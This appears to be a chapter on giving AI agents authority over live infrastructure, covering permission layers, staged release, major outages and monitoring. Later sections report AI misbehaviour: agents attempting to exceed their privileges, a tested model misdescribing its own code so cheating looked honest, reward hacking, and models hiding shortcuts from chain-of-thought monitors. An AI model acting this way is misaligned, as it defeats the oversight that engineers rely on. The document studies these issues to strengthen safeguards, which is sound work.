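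Anthropic uses its Claude models in a similar way when the company's systems for testing and releasing code break. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It usually proposes a fix as a code change, which an engineer reviews, merges and deploys. In one case, an employee reported that 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off. The employee reversed the flag, and Claude confirmed three minutes later that the error rate was back to normal.

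Another agent at Anthropic has more authority. It sends a small share of traffic through a new feature, watches for problems, and raises or lowers that share automatically. The engineer who built it gave it his own permissions, which are probably broader than the job requires.

Anthropic's engineers don't let Claude run the whole response to an outage. At a conference in March 2026, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, praised Claude's ability to search logs but described a mistake it kept making (*Can Claude Fix Itself?*). When servers lose a cache of earlier calculations, they have to redo the work, so the number of internal requests jumps just as errors appear. Claude concluded that customers were sending more requests and that the company needed more servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. He could write the correction into its instructions, but he expected Claude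 to confuse correlation with causation again in other situations.

The same habit of looking widely can also help. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a rise in server errors. Claude found about 200 accounts that were each sending exactly 22 images, then traced them to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way. Palcuie would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug, but Claude identified fraud. Both cases support using Claude to investigate, as long as someone checks its conclusions before acting on them.

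Other companies automate more of the repair process. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that go from an alert to a proposed code change without routine human involvement. The proposal doesn't itself change the live service, and the remaining check is whatever review the company requires before merging it.

Vendors sell similar tools. AWS offers DevOps Agent, which investigates incidents and writes plans for fixing them. AWS says that customers who tried the preview version cut repair times by up to 75%, but this is the best result, and the typical one is unknown. In December 2026, the start-up NeuBird launched an agent that acts as incident commander, the person who coordinates the response to an outage. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, Stevens (2026) reported that NeuBird's president said the agent could also help roll out security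 patches in seconds, subject to customers' approval. Approval will take longer than the rollout if a person actually reads each request.

### Telecoms, power grids, water and nuclear control rooms

Outside cloud computing, public examples include pilots, simulations and older forms of automatic control. Telecom companies are among the more ambitious. In March 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced RAN Guardian, an agent designed to detect performance problems in the mobile network and take corrective action. This would place it at one of the higher levels of authority, but the announcement is weaker evidence of what the agent can do than months of operating records would be.

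Grid operators have started by using AI to read documents. In July 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator, CAISO, was preparing to pilot generative AI software. The software, which can at most give advice, reads equipment outage reports that engineers had been searching by hand.

Agents have much more authority on simulated grids. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage network, has organised competitions in which agents keep a simulated grid running by switching lines and rearranging connections at substations. One competition in 2021 also rewarded agents for alerting a human operator before the agents ran into difficulty. Such warnings would matter at intermediate levels of authority, where staff need to know when to step in.

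Water utilities gave software control of set points long before language models existed. In a 2013 study, Martijn Bakker and colleagues wrote that about half of the water supply systems in the Netherlands used predictive flow control. The software forecasts demand and sets how much water a plant produces. Its task is narrow, and engineers can test it against years of demand records. Giving a language-model agent control of the same set points would make sense only if it performed clearly better than this software.

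Nuclear researchers are keeping agents further from the controls. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in a simulated control room for a gas-cooled reactor. One part of the system finds the relevant emergency procedure and maps its steps to the operators' screens. Another simulates the operators' thinking to predict delays and confusion, and a third estimates the chance of human error. If the combined risk passes a threshold, a safety gate restricts the agent to suggestions and requires a person's approval.

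This gate has two weaknesses. A language model helps estimate the risk, so the gate is not fully independent of the kind of system it restrains. And when the risk is high because the operator is overloaded, the gate gives that operator another decision to make. Xiao and colleagues' results come from a simulator, so they don't show how a crew would use the system in a working plant.

### What stands between a model and a live system

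An agent's instructions can prohibit an action, but the model may ignore or misinterpret them. Operators therefore put controls outside the model, where its output can't change them.

One such control is a narrow, typed tool, which accepts only certain kinds of input. A general command line would let the water utility's agent attempt anything its account permits. A tool called "set flow" could instead require a pump from an approved list and a number between 40 and 60. The agent could still choose a bad number in that range, but it couldn't delete the historian's records or set the flow to 600. A 2017 outage of Amazon's S3 storage service began with an overly broad removal command, and according to tianpan.co, the lesson is that operators should limit what any single command can do.

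Microsoft has built these limits into the system it uses to manage network equipment across hundreds of data centres. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe five layers of permission. A request must come from an authorised group, use a permitted tool, call a permitted function within that tool and contain permitted values. It must also fit the circumstances, for example by coming during an active incident and affecting no more than ten devices. Any layer can refuse it. The agent acts on behalf of a particular person, and its access is the overlap of three sets:

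effective access = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ permissions for the current situation.

An agent working for a senior engineer doesn't get all the engineer's powers. Microsoft's agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because the model hallucinated abilities they didn't have. The system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all.

An independent check tests an agent's proposed action against rules that the agent can't edit. Google's local controllers did this for cooling. Agent Control Plane, an open-source project, does it for cloud servers. In one of its examples, an agent finds that 15 jobs have been waiting for eight minutes, asks to raise a limit from 10 machines to 20, and gives its reasons. Separate software then approves the request, denies it or sends it to a person. The check can fail if its information is wrong, for example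 when it relies on the same faulty sensor as the agent.

Slides from a 2025 engineering conference, published by USENIX, recommend a dry run for every change, to preview its effects without applying it. A change window restricts the agent to times when suitable staff are present or demand is low. Microsoft's system grants people and playbooks temporary permission, lasting at most eight hours, to change configurations.

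The operator also needs to prepare for rollback by saving the old state before the agent acts, so that staff can restore it if the change goes wrong. This works well for a feature flag or a server setting. At a waterworks, staff can restore the old dosing rate but can't recall water that has already left the plant. Actions with irreversible effects therefore need stronger checks in advance, even if staff can quickly undo the setting.

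Microsoft's strictest measure is to keep its agents from making important changes themselves. The agents can read from network devices through an intermediary but can't write to them or to the core platform. When an agent finds a problem, it hands the work to a playbook, which at Microsoft means a fixed program that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. The company has more than 60 playbooks, and engineers can check each one in advance, as they can with a PLC's program.

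The agent still has some authority, because it helps decide which playbook to run and when. Even a thoroughly tested program for restarting a router can do damage if it restarts the wrong one. The operator therefore has to limit the inputs each playbook accepts and consider what happens if an agent runs several in a harmful order.

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes in eight months of about 450 agent operations a day. The controls refused only 0.3% of legitimate operations. This is good evidence that the permission system works as designed. These figures don't measure how many of the 1,474 playbook runs were wise, since an authorised run can still be harmful.

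Microsoft's approach also conflicts with the idea that an agent can earn the highest level of authority. However good its record, a Microsoft agent can never start the process by which several people approve a high-risk change. One argument for this limit is that an agent with a good record may still fail in new conditions or under a prompt injection, in which hidden text gives it false orders. An argument against the limit is that it can cause delays. Microsoft's agents need the person they act for to have an active session, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge can be a problem outside working hours.

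For actions that could cause severe, irreversible harm, a ceiling on the agent's authority seems the better choice, unless waiting for a person would be dangerous. Even then, engineers can often write a fixed program for the emergency in advance. For reversible work with a measurable result, such as adjusting cooling within a safe range, expanding the agent's authority after a good record makes more sense.

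### How authority grows without a decision

An agent can end up with more authority than anyone intended, even if its operator follows a careful promotion rule. In many cases, this starts with a permission granted to save time. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can work with fewer interruptions, and reviews the permissions only when the agent starts work. Other agents begin to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments.

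Temporary permissions can outlast their purpose because someone has to remember to withdraw them. Documentation for Kiro describes a command that lets the agent use all its tools without asking. It advises using the command only in development or testing, for a specific task, and resetting the permissions immediately afterwards. An engineer who uses it to fix a problem at night may forget to reset them, a risk that automatic expiry would avoid.

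Permissions can also spread from one task to another. AWS explains that on one of its platforms for running agents, the permissions of an agent's main role apply to everything the agent does. If the water utility adds write access for a Monday maintenance job, the agent also has it while answering questions on Tuesday. AWS suggests issuing temporary credentials with narrower permissions for each session, or separate credentials for each tool.

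AWS's *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies, and recommends light checks for minor changes and thorough ones for increases in autonomy. But several minor changes can add up to an increase in autonomy. For example, adding one pump to the list an agent is approved to control looks routine, but twenty such additions could give it control of the whole network.

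An agent's authority can grow even if its permissions stay the same. Suppose a planner at the water utility gets tired of copying the agent's plans into the control system and writes a short script to do it. The agent still has only read access, but the script now applies its plans to the pumps without anyone checking them. The utility never approved this move from advice to action or applied its promotion rule to it.

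To catch this, the utility has to check where the agent's output goes as well as what the agent can access. The access log shows which programs fetch the plan, so the utility only has to find out which of them can change equipment. It can also withdraw any permissions the agent hasn't used in the past few months, after checking that none is needed for a rare emergency.

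## How a faulty update spreads and how staged release limits it

When an operator promotes an agent for its good record, that record applies only to the version the operator tested. The operator and its suppliers keep changing the agent, as they do all their software, and a faulty change can reach every machine in a service within minutes.

A change passes through up to five stages: writing, checking, distribution, activation and, if it does harm, withdrawal. Suppose an engineer at the invented water utility adds a new tank to the agent's reference data, but enters its capacity of 5,000 cubic metres as 5,000 in a column that uses litres. The check replays a day from last year, before the tank existed, so the file passes. The utility sends the file to all its control rooms at once, so no site has the old version for comparison. The agent loads the new data at midnight, when the planners are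 at home. It treats the tank as a thousand times smaller than it is and stops filling it. In the morning, staff withdraw the file in a minute, but the tank takes most of the day to refill.

AI tools have sped up the writing stage more than the others. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies. Of these, 81% said AI coding tools had contributed to an outage or other live incident in the past six months. The survey found that 35% of AI-generated code went live before the engineers fully understood it. Undo, which ran the survey, sells debugging software. The 81% figure also doesn't show whether code written by people would have caused fewer incidents.

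### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which includes a sensor that runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). New versions of the sensor contain program code and go through long tests, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files of detection rules so it can respond to new kinds of attack without changing the program. It classed these files as configuration data and gave them lighter checks.

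The error dated from February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor added a new type of rule. The definition of that type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Any rule that needed the 21st field would make the sensor read memory past the end of the input list. Several checks could have caught the mismatch.

| Check | Why the fault got through |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Nothing compared the number of fields in the definition with the number in the code |
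| Twelve automated test cases | Every test rule had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in field 21, so the program never had to read it |
| Stress test | The test rule also accepted any value |
| Content Validator, a program that checks each new rule file | It trusted the definition and assumed that the sensor would supply 21 fields |
| Earlier releases to customers | These rules worked, but they had wildcards in field 21 too |

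On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules of this type, one of which needed a particular value in field 21. According to Intelligent Tech Channels, the company relied on the original tests, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases. CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC to every Windows sensor that was online and recent enough to use it, and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

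Many customers had set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the latest sensor as a precaution. This didn't help, because the setting didn't apply to rule files.

An ordinary program that reads the wrong memory usually just closes. Falcon's sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same mistake stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike described the rule-reading software as designed to handle problematic files gracefully (press release reposted by Publicnow, 2024), but the software lacked a check for this problem.

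The sensor also starts early each time a computer boots, so most affected computers loaded the bad file and crashed again before they could download the corrected one. Staff had to start each machine in safe mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key, which some organisations kept on servers that had also crashed. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

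Microsoft estimated that the update affected less than 1% of Windows machines, but large organisations owned many of those. Airlines, banks, hospitals, broadcasters and emergency call centres lost systems. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and later sued CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike corrected the field count, fixed the validator and added tests for each field. It also began releasing rule files in stages and let customers choose when to receive them. Staging is the most valuable of these changes, because it limits the damage from errors that nobody has thought to test for.

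### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, much of that traffic stopped for about three hours. The outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others, according to ThousandEyes (2025). An operator whose agent used a model from OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore have lost the agent too.

According to Cloudflare (2025), a database query generated the faulty file automatically. The file lists the traits that a machine learning model uses to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a bot. The query rebuilds the file every few minutes so that the model can keep up with new bots. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software had room for 200. The new file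 exceeded that limit, and the software that routes traffic crashed.

Cloudflare's engineers were changing the permissions gradually, one part of the database at a time. But each file that the database produced went straight to the entire network, so the gradual change didn't protect customers. If the query ran on an updated part of the database, every server got a bad file, and five minutes later a good one might replace it. The network kept failing and recovering, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time.

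An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors. Engineers spent most of the next three hours finding out what to roll back. They stopped the faulty files at 14:24 and had a good file in place by 14:30.

Customers on an older version of the traffic software saw no error pages, but the model gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away people. A bad update to an agent could likewise leave it running with no visible errors but making worse decisions.

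Cloudflare promised to check its own generated files as strictly as user input, and to add more switches for turning features off across the network. After another configuration change caused a shorter outage on 5 December, it also committed to releasing configuration in stages.

### The arithmetic of staged release

In a staged release, the operator sends a change to a small share of systems, often called a ring, and widens the release only if they stay healthy. As a first approximation,

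harm = share exposed × time before the release is stopped.

CrowdStrike's release exposed everyone at once, so the affected share was 8.5 million computers. If all of them had crashed in the first minute, the harm before withdrawal would have been

8,500,000 × 78 minutes ≈ 11 million computer-hours.

Now suppose that the company had started with 1% of those computers. They would have crashed almost immediately, and an engineer watching for lost connections might have stopped the release within ten minutes:

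85,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 14,000 computer-hours.

That is about 780 times less. The smaller share accounts for a factor of 100, and the faster response for the remaining 7.8.

This calculation leaves out repair time. It works well for a fault that ends with the rollback, but CrowdStrike's customers had computers that stayed down after the company withdrew the file. If the average computer took 24 hours to repair, which is only an assumption, the full release would have added 204 million computer-hours of downtime, compared with 11 million before the withdrawal. With a 1% ring, repairs would have added about 2 million. When staff can't undo a change remotely, the size of the first ring matters much more than how quickly they react.

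Staged release also depends on the fault appearing before the rollout is complete. If an operator sends each change to 1% of its systems for an hour, then to 10% for a day, then to the rest, a fault that appears within minutes reaches 1% of systems, and one that takes six hours reaches 10%. A fault that appears only in the first heatwave of summer will probably reach all of them.

The first ring also has to resemble the later ones. Operators like to start with quiet sites where a failure would do little harm, but an update that works at a quiet site may still fail at a busy one. A better first ring includes a few systems with heavy loads or old equipment, as long as staff there are ready to take over.

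### What counts as an update for an agent

An operator that stages new versions of its software may still miss most of the changes that affect an agent. The table gives invented examples for the water utility.

| What changes | Who can change it | How it might go wrong | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model's provider | The new model is less cautious about low tanks | Return to the old version, if the provider still offers it |
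| Instructions | The operator or the agent's vendor | A new sentence about saving electricity leads the agent to pump too little | Restore the old text |
| Tools | The operator or another software supplier | "Set flow" switches from litres per second to litres per minute | Restore the old tool and any software that works with it |
| Memory | The agent, as it works | The agent records a district's high demand during a leak and keeps planning for it | Delete the entry and any later ones based on it |
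| Reference data | The operator or an outside source | A weather service changes its temperature units | Restore the last good copy |

Memory and reference data can change many times a day, often with no one approving each change. Cloudflare's file was this kind of data, listed in the last row of the table. Amazon's incident agent gets similar updates through its stored corrections, and a false correction would reach every later session at once, without being released to a small group first.

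The provider may also change an agent without any action by the operator. Some model names always point to the provider's latest version, so an operator that uses one gets each new version the day it comes out. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and began to withdraw the change three days later, because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. A utility's agent with the same fault might approve an employee's bad plan.

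Choosing a fixed version of the model avoids most surprises of this kind, but not all. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse even though the models hadn't changed. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. An operator can look for such changes by running the same test cases on the live agent every day.

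Testing an agent once shows little, because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose that a new version mishandles a burst main in one run out of ten. A single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. With twenty runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%,

and rarer faults need many more runs. Repeating a test also helps only if the test can trigger the fault. CrowdStrike could have run its twelve cases a million times without a crash, because none of them made the program read field 21.

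A utility with a single agent can stage an update by limiting what the new version controls, since it has no fleet to divide into rings. The new version might run in shadow mode beside the old one, then control one pump, then a whole district. Meanwhile, the old version should stay ready, with a copy of its memory from before the change. Without that copy, staff could restore the old model but leave it working from notes that the faulty one wrote.

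### The outages of November 2026

Over six days in November 2026, failures hit email, air traffic control, banks, an airline, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The table draws on *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026), *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026), *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) and later statements about the first two outages.

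| Date | Service | Effect | Cause given by the organisation or its contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service | Many users lost access to email for nearly a day | A hidden Windows defect that appeared under heavy load |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Nearly all US departures stopped for about five hours | Two incompatible types of router |
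| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online problems, with delays at several other banks | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots' applications went down for 30 minutes, affecting fewer than 150 flights | A technical issue |
| 17 November | Apple | Outages at iCloud, the App Store and Apple Music | An internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | A classified network went down | Not specified |

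Several of the stated causes involved a change to a working system, though none involved an AI agent. The two best-documented outages show how a fault can get past staged release.

Microsoft at first blamed two bugs for the Exchange failure. Deutscher reported that one had gone undetected for three months and the other had appeared the day before the outage. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, instead describes one defect and three conditions that exposed it. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considered this combination normal, and the service would have kept working without the defect. A trial on a few lightly loaded servers would probably not have revealed the defect. Users had trouble from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until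 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, was replacing copper telephone lines with optical fibre. A new device in El Dorado, Arkansas, began sending thousands of connection attempts soon after a technician switched it on. Instability spread to 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m., according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). *L3Harris blames router ‘incompatibility’ in US ground stop* (Reuters, 2026) puts the disruption at more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

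*FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026) cites officials who said contractors had installed the same kind of router in the FAA's network at least 68 times without trouble. This was in effect a staged release, one site at a time, but it gave no protection because the next one could still disturb the whole network. Another router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, also malfunctioned. *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the FAA stopped further installations after the outage. An operator that adds equipment to a shared network has to limit how far each new device's traffic can travel, as well as how many devices it installs.

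The companies still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris (2026) says years of testing had not revealed the incompatibility, and it has asked a router manufacturer to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, told Burke (*L3Harris Technologies*, 2026) that the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed L3Harris, and ABC News reported that his department had asked its inspector general to investigate the company (*Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026).

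### Whether a rush to patch caused them

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, ruled out a coordinated attack and offered a broader explanation, according to Deutscher. He said companies were patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before. AI models had found thousands of software flaws in the preceding months, and each fix is a change that can go wrong. *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) reports that Clayton linked some of the outages, including the NSA's, to patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

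This explanation fits some of the outages better than others. The FAA's contractor was replacing a cable, not fixing a security flaw. Microsoft's maintenance may have included patches, but the company blamed an older defect. Apple's update and Chase's bug could have come from hurried patching, although neither company said so. Clayton's word is the only public evidence in the NSA case.

Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" about the outages. Gioino (2026) writes in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* that people in the United States sent 6.4 million outage reports to the website Downdetector that week, but that its research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend. Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush to patch. The journalist Nicole Perlroth expects worse to come and warns of a "vulnpocalypse", according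 to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*.

The pressure to patch quickly is real, even if it caused only one or two of these failures. Arun Sundararajan, also of New York University, told ABC News that detection has improved dramatically but correction has improved less. Publishing a patch adds to the pressure, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Each hour spent testing the patch before installing it then gives them another hour to exploit that flaw.

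### Patching fast or testing longer

An operator can compare the two risks with rough numbers. Suppose that it has 10,000 servers, that one patch in 200 is faulty, and that a faulty patch disables a server for 8 hours. Patching every server at once has an expected cost of

1/200 × 10,000 × 8 = 400 server-hours.

If the operator patches 1% first and always catches the fault there, the expected cost falls to 4, a saving of 396. The other 9,900 servers stay exposed to attack while it waits. If an attack would disable all of them for 72 hours, it would cost

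9,900 × 72 = 712,800 server-hours.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of an attack during the wait is below 396/712,800, or about 1 in 1,800. If attackers are already using the flaw, the chance over a full day could easily be higher for a server that anyone on the internet can reach.

But the operator could wait only an hour. The same limit would then apply to the chance of an attack in that hour, which corresponds to roughly 1 in 75 over a day. An hour is long enough to catch a crash like CrowdStrike's. It is too short to reveal a slow loss of accuracy or a fault that appears only at peak traffic, so the operator has to keep monitoring the system after the release and have the rollback ready.

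A patch for a controller deep inside a water plant can usually wait for weeks of testing while the operator blocks the vulnerable connection. An attacker has to cross several guarded boundaries to reach the controller, and a bad patch could stop treatment. A patch for the agent on the business network is more urgent if the agent reads outside email and can also write to the plant's systems.

An improvement to an agent's model or instructions is rarely as urgent as a security patch, so the operator usually has time for a long trial. The operator can also ask the vendor to deliver improvements and security patches separately. If they arrive together, the operator may have to accept an untested model to close a security hole.

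Agents such as NeuBird's may soon distribute patches as well as receive them. If an agent patches the whole fleet in seconds, staff have no time to stop a bad release. The release system should therefore enforce the size of each ring and the wait between rings, with settings the agent can't change.

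## How monitoring misses a failure

Staged release helps only if someone notices the fault in time, which is the purpose of monitoring. Instruments measure what is happening, software compares the measurements with limits, an alert reaches a person, the person understands it, and someone intervenes. If any one of these steps fails, the fault can go uncorrected.

The invented water utility's agent stopped filling a new tank because a data file listed the tank at a thousandth of its real capacity. Any link in the monitoring chain could have failed that night. Staff might not yet have connected the tank's level gauge. If the monitoring software took the capacity from the same faulty file, a nearly empty tank would have looked full. The alert might have gone to the retired planner. An operator who received it might have blamed the gauge, since the agent's plan looked normal, or understood the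 problem but not known how to override the agent. Some faults also produce nothing that instruments can measure, like the bug that reportedly went undetected for three months before Microsoft's email outage.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Monitoring failed in several ways at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, on the afternoon of August 14, 2003. The resulting blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

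FirstEnergy's operators ran their grid through an energy management system, which collects readings from substations and sends commands back. Nobody can watch all those readings at once, so operators rely on alarms that go off when a line disconnects or a value passes a limit. Shortly after 14:14 Eastern time, the alarm software stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up until its memory buffers overflowed. The system had no alert to tell operators that the alarm software had failed.

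Most of the energy management system kept collecting valid readings. Operators who knew about the failure could have checked the screens by hand, though slowly. FirstEnergy's operators didn't know, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The regional coordinator's estimation tool gives a bad result |
| 13:31 | A generating unit at Eastlake, in northern Ohio, shuts down |
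| 14:14 | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, phones about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has no record of it |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and its programs move to a backup, including the stalled one |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
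| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third does the same |
| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the IT staff that the alarms aren't working |
| 16:06 | Another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnects, and the blackout spreads out of control |

The IT staff had known for about an hour that something was wrong, because the failing servers paged them automatically, but they didn't tell the control room. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostics showed every expected program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming in.

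The operators also had clues. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. Charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and the task force found no sign that anyone noticed. When AEP called about the line at 14:32, the operator dismissed the information as inaccurate or irrelevant. A nuclear plant, field staff and regional coordinators also called.

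The three lines failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings at the time, so overload was not the cause. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

MISO, the regional coordinator, should also have seen the danger. It used a state estimator, a program that combines raw readings with a mathematical model of the grid to work out the grid's condition. Another program then simulated the loss of one more line or power plant and warned if that would overload anything else. *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the task force's interim report, explains why neither program helped. At 12:15 the estimator produced an error because its model still showed a disconnected line as working. To investigate, an analyst turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He fixed the error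 but went to lunch having forgotten to turn the trigger back on.

MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40. By then another line outside MISO's area had failed, the model was wrong again, and a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service. The tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread. MISO received signals that circuit breakers had opened on FirstEnergy's lines, but staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the signals.

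By about 15:46, the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that might have come too late. A working alarm at 15:05 would have given FirstEnergy about 40 more minutes to act. Its operators might not have used that time well, because the company didn't routinely simulate the effect of losing another line.

### A monitor for the monitor

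The Register (2004) described the alarm fault as a silent failure. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes responsibility to the people and companies who had to manage the software and the trees, not to the software or trees themselves. NERC oversees the reliability of North America's grid. FirstEnergy lacked procedures for telling operators whether their monitoring tools were working and for testing those tools after repairs.

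The company had a partial check on its monitoring system, since the servers paged the IT staff. But the pages covered the computers, not the alarms, and went to people who weren't running the grid. A better check would test whether a real alarm can reach an operator's screen, and warn the operator if it can't.

Suppose a water utility has an agent sort the night's alarms and pass on only the important ones. An empty screen at 3 a.m. could then mean that there are no important alarms or that the agent has stalled, and the person on duty needs some way to tell which.

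### What is harder with agents

FirstEnergy's staff took 88 minutes to report that the alarms had stopped, and the grid stayed up for another 24 minutes. An agent may leave much less time. ASD's ACSC warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so an agent may take hundreds more actions before someone has finished reading about one.

An agent's logs are also harder to use than those of a conventional controller. A programmable logic controller's log might show that a valve opened at 02:10, while the one important command in an agent's log can be surrounded by long chains of reasoning, copied documents and repeated attempts. If separate agents plan a payment, look up the account and send the money, each may keep its own log, and an investigator may be unable to tell from any one of them why the money went to the wrong place.

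Some actions don't appear in the logs. The utility might record that its agent asked a tool to set a pump to 50 litres a second. If the tool runs on a supplier's server, the utility may not see how the supplier converted the request or what else the tool did with it.

A wrong action can also come with a convincing report. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing an Anthropic model on tasks that tempt models to cheat. The model's written explanations seemed so honest that peralice first suspected the grading software of false positives. On closer inspection, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what its solution did. peralice calls the work very tentative, but it suggests that a reviewer who reads only an agent's summary can miss a failure.

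### Drift below the alarm threshold

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as real conditions move away from those a model was built on, and it can happen without any single day looking abnormal. CISA notes that changes to a production process can cause drift.

Suppose that the error in the agent's daily demand forecast averages zero, with a standard deviation of 3%, and that an alarm goes off when a day's error exceeds 10%. Customers' habits then change, and actual demand runs 2% above the forecast on average. To set off the alarm, a day now has to miss by another 8 percentage points, or

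8 / 3 ≈ 2.7 standard deviations.

If the errors are normally distributed, that happens about once every 260 days. Meanwhile, the tanks end most days lower than planned, leaving the utility less water in reserve for a burst main.

An average over 30 days reveals the problem much sooner, because random errors partly cancel out. Its standard deviation is only

3% / √30 ≈ 0.55%,

so a shift of 2% stands out clearly. This assumes that one day's error says nothing about the next. In practice a hot spell can push a whole fortnight in the same direction, so staff would have to check the weather before blaming the agent.

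Monitoring software can miss drift if it keeps recalculating what counts as normal from recent data, because each month's slightly worse results become the standard for the next. The utility should also compare the agent's results with a fixed record from its approved trial. Someone will have to update that record when the town grows, but should not do so just to stop the alerts.

### Whether written reasoning can serve as a monitor

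Many current models write out their reasoning, usually called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. In principle, a monitor that reads this text could stop a harmful action before it happens, whereas a level gauge can only register the result. OpenAI tested the idea in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). GPT-4o checked the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, during coding tasks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut, for example by making a test pass without doing the work. Monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

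Monitoring a model's reasoning catches a shortcut only if the reasoning mentions it. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints into questions and found that models often used the hints without mentioning them in their reasoning.

Training can accidentally make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), open talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

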